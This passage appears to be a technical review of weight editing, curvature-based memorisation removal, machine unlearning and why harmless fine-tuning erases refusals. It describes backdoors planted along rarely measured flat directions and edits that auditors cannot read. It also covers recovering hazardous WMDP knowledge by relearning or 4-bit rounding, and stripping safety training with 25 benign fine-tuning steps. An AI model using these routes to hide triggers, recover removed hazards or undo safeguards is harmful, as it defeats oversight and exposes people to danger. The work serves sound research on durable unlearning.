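AlphaEdit, an earlier method that Junfeng Fang and colleagues presented in 2025, extends MEMIT. MEMIT changes many facts at once by adjusting several feed-forward matrices so that the activations for a given subject lead to a new answer. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) describes AlphaEdit as MEMIT's objective with a null-space projection added.

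AlphaEdit restricts edits to the null space of the activations. For every activation vector a that the retained text sends into a layer, the change ΔW to that layer's matrix must satisfy ΔW·a = 0. The layer's output on that text then stays the same, as does everything computed from it. To first order, the edit δ therefore changes no output (Jδ = 0 for every retained example). Since G is an average of JᵀSJ, δᵀGδ = 0, so every direction that AlphaEdit permits is also in the null space of G.

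G also permits some changes that AlphaEdit does not. These changes alter a layer's output, but in a way that has no effect on what later layers compute. In K-FAC's terms, the curvature λμ is zero if either factor is zero, but AlphaEdit accepts only directions with μ = 0. Suppose that retained text uses 4,000 of a layer's 4,096 input patterns, and that 1,000 of its 4,096 output patterns have no effect on the loss. AlphaEdit can then use 96 × 4,096 directions, or about 2% of the total. CrispEdit can use those and another 4,000 × 1,000, or about 26% in all.

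Ikram and colleagues prove this containment for exact null spaces. In practice, both methods use approximate null spaces, and the containment can fail for these. A weak input pattern may fall below AlphaEdit's cutoff but be paired with an output pattern so influential that λμ exceeds CrispEdit's cutoff.

### How well the edits take, and what they cost

Ikram and colleagues began with a network small enough to compute its Hessian exactly. They trained an image classifier to 99% accuracy on handwritten digits (MNIST), then fine-tuned it on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) while projecting each gradient away from the sharp directions of the digit loss. They varied γ from about 0.2 to 0.9999999 and recomputed the projection whenever the weights had changed by more than 25%. The exact Hessian gave the best trade-off between accuracy on the two datasets. The Gauss-Newton matrix came close,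 and K-FAC's results were reasonably close to those of Gauss-Newton. Projecting away from the activations alone, as AlphaEdit does, gave a clearly worse trade-off.

They then made 3,000 edits to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-weight language model. They measured curvature on Wikipedia text and edited one matrix in each of five layers, which took about four minutes. A second language model judged the edited model's freely written answers. The table shows results as percentages for edits from ZsRE, a set of factual questions. MMLU contains exam questions, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and IFEval contains instructions about the form of an answer.

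| Model | Edits correct, with a question template | Edits correct, bare question | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.1 | 2.9 | 69.5 | 73.5 | 69.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 46.8 | 9.9 | 69.3 | 50.0 | 45.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 52.7 | 45.5 | 47.7 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 57.4 | 69.5 | 76.0 | 67.9 |
| CrispEdit, sequential | 71.1 | 72.8 | 67.8 | 74.0 | 70.2 |

Plain fine-tuning here is CrispEdit without the projection, so the difference between those two rows is the effect of avoiding sharp directions. Each GSM8K score comes from 200 problems and has a standard error of about three points, so CrispEdit's apparent gain over the original model is too small to distinguish from noise.

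Plain fine-tuning, which faces no restriction, teaches the model nearly all of the new facts. The fine-tuned model scores 99.1% when the test supplies the correct answer's earlier tokens. It appears to learn fewer facts than under restricted editing because, when it writes freely, it tends to repeat the new answer over and over, and the judge marks that as wrong. Preserving the model's general abilities therefore also raises the measured success of the edits.

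On bare questions from two other datasets, AlphaEdit got more edits right than CrispEdit, 50.5% against 38.4% on CounterFact and 73.9% against 28.4% on WikiBigEdit, but it weakened the model's other abilities. CrispEdit's ZsRE edits also lowered the IFEval score of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights from 48.3% to 32.8%.

A higher γ restricts edits to flatter directions. On ZsRE, success with the template was 80.5% at γ = 0.7 but only 37.8% at γ = 0.99, so the edits needed directions that γ = 0.99 rules out. With these edits, the GSM8K score stayed between 73% and 77.5% at every threshold tested. At γ = 0.7, the permitted directions may hold almost 30% of the total estimated curvature, so "flat" mostly means "outside the sharpest group". Loosening the limit too far does harm on some data, since CounterFact edits at γ = 0.5 reduced the GSM8K score to 43.5%.

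The sequential version of CrispEdit makes its edits in rounds of 100. After each round, it computes K-FAC covariances on the new edits and adds them to a running average, so that later rounds avoid directions that are sharp for earlier edits. After 30 rounds, the edited model answered 71.1% of the ZsRE questions correctly with the template, compared with 80.5% when CrispEdit made all the edits at once. Ordinary sequential fine-tuning ended at 3.6%. The sequential version scored 66.5% on CounterFact and 66.7% on WikiBigEdit. Earlier edits therefore survive later ones quite well, but only because the later rounds are designed to avoid disturbing them. Someone who downloads the model and fine-tunes it for another purpose doesn't have the covariances and has no reason to use them.

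### What later training and inspection do to null-space edits

Ikram and colleagues did not test whether their edits would survive later, unrelated fine-tuning or whether an auditor could detect them. The closest evidence concerns AlphaEdit. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (2025), Cheng, Youssef and colleagues edited several language models, fine-tuned them on common-sense questions and checked which edits still worked.

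How well edits survive fine-tuning depends heavily on the model. With 100 ZsRE edits on GPT2-XL, fine-tuning all the weights cut AlphaEdit's success rate from 97% to 18%, while MEMIT's stayed at about 80%. On Llama 2, AlphaEdit's rate fell from 93% and MEMIT's from 86%, both to between 21% and 23%. On GPT-J, both stayed at about 98%. AlphaEdit's edits are often more fragile than MEMIT's, but not always. Some caution is warranted with individual figures, because the same row of MEMIT results for Llama 2 appears under two different datasets.

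Cheng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can freely overwrite what the null space stores, because it does not affect the fine-tuning loss. But the decay formula implies that training does not change an edit if the fine-tuning loss has no slope along it. Their explanation therefore requires the new data to produce activations that the retained text did not, so that directions flat for the retain loss are no longer flat for the fine-tuning loss. This is plausible for common-sense questions, but they did not measure it.

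An edit can also fail even if its own weights don't change. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned only the layers that AlphaEdit had not edited, the success rate for 1,000 edits fell from 100% to 60%. Fine-tuning those layers changed the inputs to the edited matrices and the way their outputs were processed. The decay formula can't describe this loss, because the weight difference in the edited layers had not shrunk.

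Part of the fragility may be common to edits in general. In experiments on GPT2-XL, *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that edited facts survived fine-tuning less well than facts learned in pretraining.

Null-space edits are hard for an auditor to read but not especially hard to remove. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained part of a model to name the newly inserted answer from the edited weights alone, without a prompt about the fact or a copy of the original weights. This worked for 91% to 99% of edits made with ROME, an older method that adds a rank-one matrix to one weight matrix, but for only 2% to 3% of edits made with AlphaEdit, a null-space method. They attribute the difference to AlphaEdit's weaker emphasis on the new answer.

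To reverse an edit, Youssef and colleagues split each edited matrix into its singular components and deleted the largest ones. On ROME edits, deleting at most 15 components restored the original answer in 63% to 95% of cases, depending on the model. AlphaEdit required far more deletion, with best results of 81% on GPT2-XL after removing 475 components and 64% on Llama 3 after removing 2,162, about half of the components in each Llama 3 matrix. They found these numbers by comparing the output with the original answers, which a real auditor would not have. They confirmed that the model kept its other abilities in only one setting, ROME edits with 15 components removed, so the effect of deleting thousands is unclear. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) aims to undo one edit and leave others in place by shrinking only chosen entries within the top components.

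### What happens when the flat directions are deleted

Trained models already use the flat directions that CrispEdit treats as free for edits. Merullo and colleagues tested what these directions store by deleting them. In the seven-billion-weight OLMo-2 model, they expressed two feed-forward matrices in each of three late layers in the K-FAC eigenbasis. They kept the sharpest directions, up to 60% of the total curvature, and set the matrices' components along all the others to zero. Unlike CrispEdit's mask, which blocks new changes along sharp directions, this one removes what the model has already stored in flat directions.

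They had reason to expect an effect on memorised text because, in a nearby layer, the flattest half of the directions responded 23% more strongly to passages the model had memorised than to other text. The sharpest tenth responded 26% more strongly to the other text. The table shows the percentage scores before and after the deletion.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorised training passages exactly | 99.9 | 3.4 |
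| Reciting memorised historical quotations exactly | 99.9 | 16.1 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 |
| Fact recall (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 |
| Fact recall (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 |
| TriviaQA with the relevant article supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 |
| Science questions with the relevant fact supplied | 88.8 | 89.4 |
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 |

After the edit, recitation nearly vanished, the model got worse at arithmetic and fact recall, and its performance hardly changed on tasks whose prompts supplied the facts. In one mathematics problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Recall fell most for rare facts. Accuracy on who runs a given company fell by 78% of its original value, while accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points.

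Logical reasoning was largely preserved on average, but performance fell on some tests that seem to require arithmetic, such as object counting, where accuracy dropped from 62.4% to 39.6%.

The deletion also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, rose from 19.04 to 22.84, which means the average loss rose by 0.18 nats per token. The edit moved the weights all the way to zero along a great many flat directions at once.

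Merullo and colleagues got cleaner evidence from an experiment with images, where they controlled what the network had to memorise. They gave random labels to 10% of an image classifier's training pictures, which it could learn only by memorising them. After they deleted the flat directions in two layers, the classifier gave the memorised label for 3.5% of these pictures, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

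It is less certain that curvature itself separates memorised from general knowledge. Merullo and colleagues also tried deleting the smallest singular components of the matrices, which requires no loss function or data. On the language model with seven billion weights, this cut exact recitation to 3.0% for training passages and 17.5% for quotations, about as well as K-FAC did. K-FAC had a clearer advantage on the images and on quotations in a model with one billion weights, where recitation was 27.7% with K-FAC and 39.6% with the simpler method.

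Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have removed the memories, and they expect the text to resurface after further training. Even changing where a prompt began raised the average length of the recited text from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They also warn that a flat direction might hold precise mechanisms for a specialised task instead of memorised items, which could explain the damage to arithmetic. They add that their estimates of the smallest eigenvalues may contain numerical errors.

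### Flat on average, large where it appears

A direction that stores a rare behaviour can look flat because its effect on the loss is averaged over many examples. Each private direction described earlier was sharp for one example in a thousand but flat on average, and a backdoor's trigger can be far rarer than that.

Editing a single fact can greatly change a model's output on prompts about that fact. On such prompts, Youssef and colleagues measured an average KL divergence of 6 to 12 nats between the original model and the ROME-edited one, depending on the model. If these prompts make up one in a million and the other answers stay the same, the average divergence over all prompts is about 0.00001 nats.

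Sampling makes the problem worse, because an editor measures curvature on a limited amount of text. The main CrispEdit runs used 10,000 samples from Wikipedia. A phrase that occurs in one text in a million has about a 1% chance of appearing in a sample of that size. If it doesn't appear, the measured curvature is exactly zero along any direction that matters only for that phrase, and the projection allows edits along it. An editor could then destroy rare knowledge without noticing, and someone planting a backdoor could greatly change the model's answers on that phrase without using any barred direction.

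## Why does unlearned knowledge come back so quickly?

Unlearning uses two sets of text, a forget set that the model should lose and a retain set that it should keep. The simplest method, gradient ascent, trains the model to raise its loss on the forget set. That loss has no upper limit, so gradient ascent by itself tends to wreck the model. Most versions therefore also minimise the loss on the retain set, a combination known as gradient difference.

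Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adds a brake. Let r be the log-probability of a forget-set text under the current model minus its log-probability under the original one. NPO multiplies the gradient-ascent step for that text by

2/(1 + e^(−βr))

where β is a constant, say 0.1. The factor is 1 at the start, when r = 0. Once the text has become 20 nats less likely, it is 0.24, so the push weakens as the model forgets.

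Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains the model so that its activations on forget-set text move towards a random vector, while a second loss term keeps activations on retain text near their old values. A newer, related method, MLP Breaking, changes the output of each feed-forward layer on forget-set text until it is at right angles to the original output.

All of these methods make the model answer badly, but a model can answer badly while its weights still hold the answer.

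### A test for hidden knowledge

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. If unlearning has removed the date, the weights afterwards should not differ predictably between the two histories. Nobody can check this directly, so they propose a substitute:

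1. Split the facts at random into two groups, T and V, chosen so that knowing T does not help anyone guess V.
2. Unlearn both groups.
3. Fine-tune the model on T.
4. Measure its accuracy on V.

If accuracy on V returns, the weights must still have contained V. Earlier relearning tests often trained and tested on the same material, so it was hard to tell whether the model had recovered a fact or learned it again.

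Deeb and Roger ran the test on Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. Their recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining. For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was above 88% for every method they tried. They tested dates of twentieth-century events, exam questions, and questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity. Harsher unlearning did not help much. Even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy on retained material to 25%, retraining brought back most of the dates.

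The 88% figure slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because random guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. If the original model scores 60%, an 88% recovery rate means about 79% of its above-chance accuracy returned. Even if the knowledge were completely removed, the recovery rate would be 42%.

The one exception was a set of invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger taught the model by fine-tuning and then unlearned. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, close to what guessing would give. Benchmarks that first teach a model the facts it is going to forget may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it is. The test can also miss hidden knowledge if a method hides each fact in a different part of the network, because exposing T might then not expose V.

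Later tests mostly agree about the older methods. When Xiao and colleagues repeated the procedure in 2026 on cybersecurity questions from WMDP, NPO cut accuracy from 57.6% to 23.9%, and retraining on T returned it to 57.1%. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that RMU and a variant of it regained 27 and 30 percentage points after a modest relearning attack. Some other models in that comparison recovered little, but only because unlearning had ruined their general abilities, so their low recovery doesn't show that the unlearning was robust. Newer methods can be vulnerable too. *BLADE* (2026) reports that one pass of fine-tuning on the forget set degraded both its own method and a recent competitor, although that attack trains on the facts it tests.

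Researchers can also look for hidden knowledge without retraining. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) copies activations from the unlearned model into the original, one layer at a time, and checks whether the original can still produce the answer from them. If it can, the unlearned model has kept the information in a readable form. The paper's score separated models that had seen the facts from models that had not with an area under the curve of 0.971, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A common measure of overlap between the model's answer and the true one reached 0.722. The method needs a reference model trained without the forgotten data, which is seldom available outside benchmarks.

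### Why training on some facts restores others

Training on T restores V even though V can't be guessed from T. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) attributes this to unlearning disrupting representations that the facts share. Unlearning can make a model less likely to say that the capital of France is Paris by removing the fact, but also by disrupting how the model represents "capital", or "is" as a cue for an answer. In the paper's example, unlearning the sentence about Paris also weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as much. Retraining on a few facts repairs the shared representations, which restores the other facts too.

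In the earlier dataset of a thousand examples, the curvature is 100 along each private direction and 1 along the common one. If each example is a fact, an editor can raise the loss on every fact by 0.5 either by moving the weights by 1 along the common direction or by moving them by 0.1 along each of the thousand private directions.

Now suppose an attacker trains on 800 of the facts with step size 0.005. The edit along the common direction halves in about 140 steps, which restores all thousand facts, including the 200 the attacker does not have. The average loss has curvature 100/800 = 0.125 along the private directions of the attacker's own facts, so the edit there takes about 1,100 steps to halve. The attacker's loss has no slope along the other 200 private directions, so training does not restore facts removed along those directions.

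This qualifies the earlier argument that unlearning can hardly avoid fast relearning. That argument holds when the attacker trains on the forgotten facts themselves. An attacker who had the missing 200 facts could halve the edit along their directions in about 280 steps, but would have little need to get those facts from the model.

In 50 unlearning runs, Sondej and Yang found that forgetting mostly survived fine-tuning if it took place while the retain loss was within 0.1% of its starting value. Forgetting after that point was usually reversible. They chose the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, so it may not carry over to other models. The pattern still fits the example, since damage to shared machinery would raise the retain loss and damage to private directions would not.

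The CIR method is designed to avoid changing what is shared during unlearning. It works on the two vectors that K-FAC uses, the activation entering a layer and the gradient at its output. CIR finds the principal components of each, the directions in which the vectors vary most over the forget set. It removes the mean, the top 24 activation components and the top 36 gradient components, and builds the update from what remains.

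Sondej and Yang stopped CIR when the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, but let the competing methods raise it by up to 3%. CIR still reduced accuracy after relearning by at least 30 times as much as the best competitor did. The ratio is so large partly because the competitor had so little effect. Accuracy could fall by fewer than 40 points before reaching chance, so the competitor reduced it by little more than one point at most.

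### Minor Component Unlearning

Xiao and colleagues measured where unlearning and relearning act. They recorded the outputs of the feed-forward layers of Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set and computed their principal components, v₁, v₂ and so on, in order of decreasing variance σₖ². Let h₀ be an activation in the original model, hᵤ the same activation after unlearning, and hᵣ its value after relearning. For each component they calculate

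change ratio = |(hᵤ − h₀)·vₖ| / Σⱼ |(hᵤ − h₀)·vⱼ|

recovery ratio = (hᵤ − hᵣ)·vₖ / (hᵤ − h₀)·vₖ

The change ratio is the component's share of the total change from unlearning. The recovery ratio is the fraction of the component's change that relearning reversed. If unlearning takes an activation from 5 to 1 along some component and relearning brings it back to 4.6, the recovery ratio is 3.6/4, or 0.9.

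Unlearning mostly altered the few dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. The minor components changed little, and relearning reversed a smaller share of that change. This held for gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and MLP Breaking, including when these methods trained only small low-rank matrices added to the model.

Their theory predicts that after T steps of relearning

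recovery ratio ≈ 1 − e^(−cσₖ²T)

where c is a constant. If cσₖ²T = 3 for a dominant component, 95% of the change along it has been reversed. A component with a hundredth of the variance has recovered by only 3% at the same moment.

Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) uses this difference. It removes the part of each activation that lies along the mean or the top K components, with K between 1 and 64, then computes the RMU or MLP Breaking loss on what is left. Moving an activation along a removed direction no longer lowers the loss, so the training signal points into the minor components. But the weights are not constrained, so a weight change that follows this signal can still disturb the dominant components somewhat.

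The table shows percentage accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions, along with the loss on Wikipedia text relative to the original model.

| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | Wikipedia loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | – | 1.000 |
| NPO | 23.9 | 57.1 | 1.578 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 1.207 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 1.132 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 1.105 |
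| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 1.001 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 1.001 |

CIR lowers accuracy after relearning by 18.6 points, and adding MCU lowers it by another 5.6. Without CIR, MCU lowers it by only 3.8 points. Combining CIR with sharpness-aware minimisation brought accuracy on these questions down to 28.5%, lower than CIR with MCU did, but it did worse than CIR with MCU on the biology questions. Xiao and colleagues emphasise that MCU shrinks the gap between accuracy before and after relearning from 17.0 points to 5.7, but about half of that improvement comes from higher accuracy before relearning.

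The sample is small as well. The cybersecurity set has 203 questions and V contains a fifth of them, so 5.6 points is about two questions. They also chose K partly by accuracy after relearning, the same measure they report. But adding MCU to MLP Breaking and CIR lowered accuracy after relearning in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets, which is hard to attribute to chance.

A harsher attack trained the unlearned model's activations on T to match the original model's. Unlearning by gradient ascent failed completely against it, with accuracy on V rising from 25.2% to 58.6%. With CIR and MCU, accuracy rose only from 25.8% to 28.7%. This suggests that MCU does more than obstruct one particular training loss, although an attacker with the original model would have no need to attack the unlearned one.

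### Are minor components flat directions?

In these results, the edits that survived best barely changed the loss on ordinary text and avoided the strongest directions in the activations. This is the opposite of what we would expect if edits in flat directions were always the easy ones to undo.

A component is "minor" here if a layer's activations vary little along it on the forget set. This describes activations, while curvature describes weights and depends on a loss. K-FAC's curvature estimate, λμ, partly links the two, because weights that act on a minor component have a small input factor μ on the forget set. The forget-set loss is therefore flat along these weights, as is the loss of an attacker who trains on similar facts, unless the output factor λ is large enough to compensate.

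For a single linear layer trained on squared error, λ is the same for every output, so the decay formula becomes e^(−sμt), which matches Xiao and colleagues' recovery formula. Relearning is therefore slow in the minor components because the relearning loss is nearly flat along the weights that act on them.

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) provides separate evidence for the link to the retain loss. Retain text had about four times as much variance per component in the top group of the forget set's principal components as in the bottom group, so minor components tend to be flat for the retain loss too. In a simulated attack with 50 steps of fine-tuning, 34% of the attacker's update within the analysed components fell in the top 50. Four existing unlearning methods put 33% to 41% of their updates there, while the RepSelect method put only about 6% there.

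The paper describes the minor components as specific to the forget set, but its figures only partly support this. Forget-set text varied 3.6 to 4.3 times as much as retain text along the top components, but only 1.3 to 1.4 times as much along the bottom ones, so the top components are more specific to the forget set in relative terms. Editing the minor components does less damage because retain text varies little along them in absolute terms.

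RepSelect resembles CIR but shrinks the strongest components instead of deleting them. Sondej and colleagues stopped every method when the KL divergence from the original model on Wikipedia text reached 0.01 nats. After relearning, the drop in the probability of the correct answer was 4 to 40 times as large with RepSelect as with the best of five other methods.

The version they now recommend uses retain data to decide what to shrink. Let g be the gradient of the forget loss and F the Fisher information matrix on retain data. Among all small weight changes with the same KL divergence on retain data, the one that raises the forget loss most is proportional to F⁻¹g. This change divides the component of g along each eigenvector of F by the retain curvature in that direction, so it favours flat directions. Dividing by retain variance approximates this. In their follow-up tests, this approximation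 worked better than the version based on forget-set components. Choosing directions that are flat for the retain loss thus made unlearning harder to reverse.

Training still restores sharp directions faster than flat ones. Malekmohammadi, Lee and Xiong (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Parameter Selection for Machine Unlearning*, find that the weights with the largest entries on the Hessian's diagonal contribute most to unlearning. By the decay formula, those weights would probably also recover fastest if a later user trained on the same material.

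### How well does the theory hold?

Xiao and colleagues derive their formula by treating activations as linear functions of the weights near the starting point, and by assuming that a training step on one text moves the activations on every other text by the same amount. The second assumption cannot be literally true, because unlearning could then never affect the forget set while sparing the retain set. The derivation shows that relearning gradients are larger along dominant components, but not that they move activations back towards their original values at a rate proportional to the variance. This rate does hold for the linear layer above, but for a whole language model the formula is better treated as a guess that gets the order of the components right.

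They also assume that the attacker's data share the forget set's dominant components. This is reasonable when the attacker trains on other facts from the same field, as in all of these tests. The assumption would fail if the attacker's data varied strongly along components that are minor in the forget set. Training on V itself is the extreme case of this.

Finally, the formula protects minor components only for a limited time. A component with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to recover, but it does recover. To explain why it might never do so, Xiao and colleagues add an argument about noise. Let ρ be the share of a component's variance that texts on the same topic have in common. For a batch of B examples, the ratio of signal to noise in the relearning gradient is about

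√(Bρ/(1 − ρ))

With 16 examples, this is 12 for ρ = 0.9 and 0.4 for ρ = 0.01. The attacker with ρ = 0.01 sees mostly noise in any one batch, but over thousands of batches the noise averages out and a weak signal accumulates. The protection is therefore permanent only if ρ is exactly zero, as it is for the private directions in the example above. The relearning runs on WMDP lasted 100 epochs, and Xiao and colleagues report the best smoothed accuracy during the run, so the measured resistance does not depend on a very short attack.

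### Losing the edit by rounding

Unlearned knowledge can also return without any training. To save memory, many people quantise a model before running it, rounding each weight to one of a small number of evenly spaced values. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of this on models that had unlearned news articles or the Harry Potter books. With unlearning methods that also protected the retain set, the models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision, and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits had little effect.

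Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery to the small size of the edits. When weights are quantized to N bits, the spacing between permitted values is the largest weight in a group divided by 2^(N−1). If that weight is 0.1, the spacing is 0.0125 at 4 bits and 0.0008 at 8 bits. Unlearning usually uses a low learning rate to protect other abilities, so most weights move much less than 0.0125 and round to the same 4-bit value as before unlearning.

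Some weights do cross a boundary. If every weight moves by 0.0001 and the weights are spread evenly between boundaries, one in 125 will change its 4-bit value, jumping by the full 0.0125. The average change is the same as before rounding, so rounding may not erase the edit entirely. But the rounded edit is about 11 times as long, and nearly all of the extra length is noise.

Wang, Deng and colleagues offer another explanation in a September 2026 reply, *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*. They argue that unlearning ends in a sharp basin of the forget loss, so even a small displacement brings the knowledge back. They found that rounding to 4 bits raised the remaining knowledge of the news articles from about 13% to 54%. To support their explanation, they plot the forget and retain losses along two random directions, and the forget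 loss is much sharper.

Sharpness may contribute, but Zhang and colleagues' scores look more like a return to the original model. After gradient ascent with a retain loss, one model scored 28.9 on the forgotten news and 34.2 on the retained news. Rounding its weights raised these scores to 50.1 and 47.7, close to the rounded original's 54.4 and 48.2. A random push out of a sharp basin would not normally improve the score on the retained news too.

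If the problem is that unlearning changes the weights too little, larger changes should help. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) confines unlearning to low-rank matrices, which allows a much higher learning rate, and merges the matrices into the weights before rounding. For NPO with a retain loss on the Harry Potter books, this raised the 4-bit score on retained material from 50.2 to 58.1. Wang and colleagues instead add simulated rounding noise during unlearning to weights where the forget loss is sharp and the retain loss is flat. In the news example, their method kept the score on forgotten material at 28.3 after rounding, but the score on retained material was only 32.8.

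The unlearning loss also affects how much knowledge returns. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), rounding to 4 bits raised all four measures of remaining knowledge for NPO and its simplified version, SimNPO, in one case from 0 to 71. All four fell for RMU, which acts on activations. *KUDA* (2026), which also acts on activations, kept its effect at 4 bits too. Forgetting well at full precision does not guarantee that knowledge stays suppressed after rounding. The method that forgot best in *DurableUn* (2026) had the largest relative recovery, although that comparison kept small trained matrices separate from a 4-bit base model, and merged models behaved differently. The optimiser also matters. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025) reports that methods that estimate gradients from loss values alone forget less well at first but withstand both rounding and relearning better.

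Concentrating an edit in a few directions helps it survive rounding but can also make it easy to remove. LUNAR, for example, retrains one feed-forward matrix so that the model answers questions about the forget set with replies such as "I don't know". In one test on invented contracts, the resulting weight difference was nearly rank one, so a single direction accounted for almost all of it. Removing that direction restored the forgotten answers. Even without the original weights, an attacker could estimate the direction by comparing activations on questions the model refused with activations on questions it answered, and this recovered a good part of the knowledge.

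## Why does harmless fine-tuning undo safety training?

Unlearned knowledge returns after training on related facts, but refusals can vanish after training on examples that have nothing to do with safety. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a Llama model with eight billion weights extra safety training on 256 examples, after which it gave no unsafe answers on a benchmark of harmful requests. They then fine-tuned it for only 25 steps on 100 ordinary instructions and answers from the public Alpaca dataset. Afterwards it gave unsafe answers to 85.7% of the harmful requests.

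If safety depends on a small part of the model, fine-tuning for an unrelated task should mostly miss that part, so it is puzzling that harmless fine-tuning undoes safety training. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei and colleagues (2024) looked for regions that matter for refusals but not for general usefulness. The regions they found held about 3% of the weights, or about 2.5% of the ranks (the independent components of the weight matrices). Deleting them broke the model's safety but barely affected its usefulness.

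### What a random update would do

Springer and colleagues make this expectation precise by treating the update as a step in a random direction. If a model has n weights and safety depends on d directions, about d/n of the step's squared length lies in those directions. The chance of a much larger share shrinks exponentially with d.

Suppose a model has eight billion weights and safety depends on 1,000 directions, each with curvature 100. The average curvature over all directions is then 100,000 divided by eight billion, or 0.0000125. A random step of length 1 would change the model's answers to harmful requests by about 0.000006 nats. A step of the same length within those 1,000 directions would change them by 50 nats, about eight million times as much.

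Shiromani's curvature measurements showed that real fine-tuning updates are not random. Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning attacks that need few resources still worked when they limited how much the safety-critical regions could change. Fine-tuning can therefore break refusals without altering the weights that seem to produce them, much as training the unedited layers disrupted facts edited in with AlphaEdit.

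### How a path can bend into the sensitive directions

An update can start out missing the sensitive directions and still end up in them, according to Springer and colleagues. Let F be the Fisher for one safety skill, measured at the aligned model, and let P be the projection onto its d sharpest directions. Let g and H be the gradient and Hessian of the fine-tuning loss at the same point. Their Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

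1. Low-rank sensitivity: the d sharpest directions of F each have a curvature of at least λ, and the remaining eigenvalues add up to at most a small number ε.
2. Initial orthogonality: the fine-tuning gradient has almost no component in those directions, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
3. Curvature coupling: the vector Hg does have a component in them, so ‖F^½PHg‖ ≥ γ for some positive γ.

If training follows the gradient continuously, the weights start with velocity −g. After a short time t, the gradient has changed by about −tHg, and the path has bent:

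θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −tg + ½t²Hg

The first term misses the sensitive directions, but the second does not.

In a toy model with two weights, x and y, the safety loss depends only on x, with curvature 100, and the fine-tuning loss is −y + 0.1xy. Fine-tuning starts at x = y = 0, where its loss has no slope along x, so at first only y moves. As y grows, the 0.1xy term creates a slope along x, and x begins to move too. After time t, y is about t and x is about −0.05t², so the safety loss has risen by about ½ × 100 × (0.05t²)² = 0.125t⁴. The rise is only 0.008 nats at t = 0.5, when a safety check would find almost nothing wrong, but it reaches 2 nats by t = 2.

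In general, the leading term of the lower bound is γ²t⁴/8, where γ equals 1 in this example. If the gradient already had a component in the sensitive directions, the damage would begin at once and grow as t².

Springer and colleagues conclude that projecting updates into a null space protects safety only temporarily. That conclusion applies to methods that check only the first gradient. A method that projects every step away from the original sensitive directions never moves the weights along them, however much the unprojected path would have curved. It can still fail if the sensitive directions rotate during training.

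### How much does the theorem establish?

The bound applies only to early training in models that meet the condition. Springer and colleagues call the damage "structurally inevitable", but the third part of the condition already assumes the coupling that causes it. Some coupling is likely in any real network, but its practical importance depends on how large γ is, which the theorem does not estimate.

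The theorem also assumes that the aligned model's answers match the ideal ones exactly, so that any change makes them worse. An appendix weakens this assumption but still requires that no small change to the weights could improve safety to first order. Real models are unlikely to meet even this requirement. Before any extra safety training, Guo and colleagues' Llama model gave unsafe answers to 6.2% of the harmful requests. Drift in a model like that could make it safer or less safe.

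The proof of the fourth-power law also has a gap. It subtracts a remainder that grows as t³, but the expansion is valid only for small t, where t³ is larger than t⁴. A more careful expansion does give a leading t⁴ term if the initial gradient has exactly no effect on the safety answers. But the curvature of the network's outputs along g then adds a second term of the same order, which could cancel the first. If the initial overlap is small but not zero, its effect dominates at first, so the fourth power could describe only a later period.

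Finally, the theorem describes plain gradient descent. With Adam, the first step can have a component in the sensitive directions even when the gradient has none.

### What the overlap score predicts

To test the first part of the condition, Springer and colleagues computed gradients on 100 safe answers to sensitive prompts. They used random projection to compress the gradients for each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers, then built a Fisher information matrix from them. Its eigenvalues fell steeply, but some of that steepness comes from the method, since a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues.

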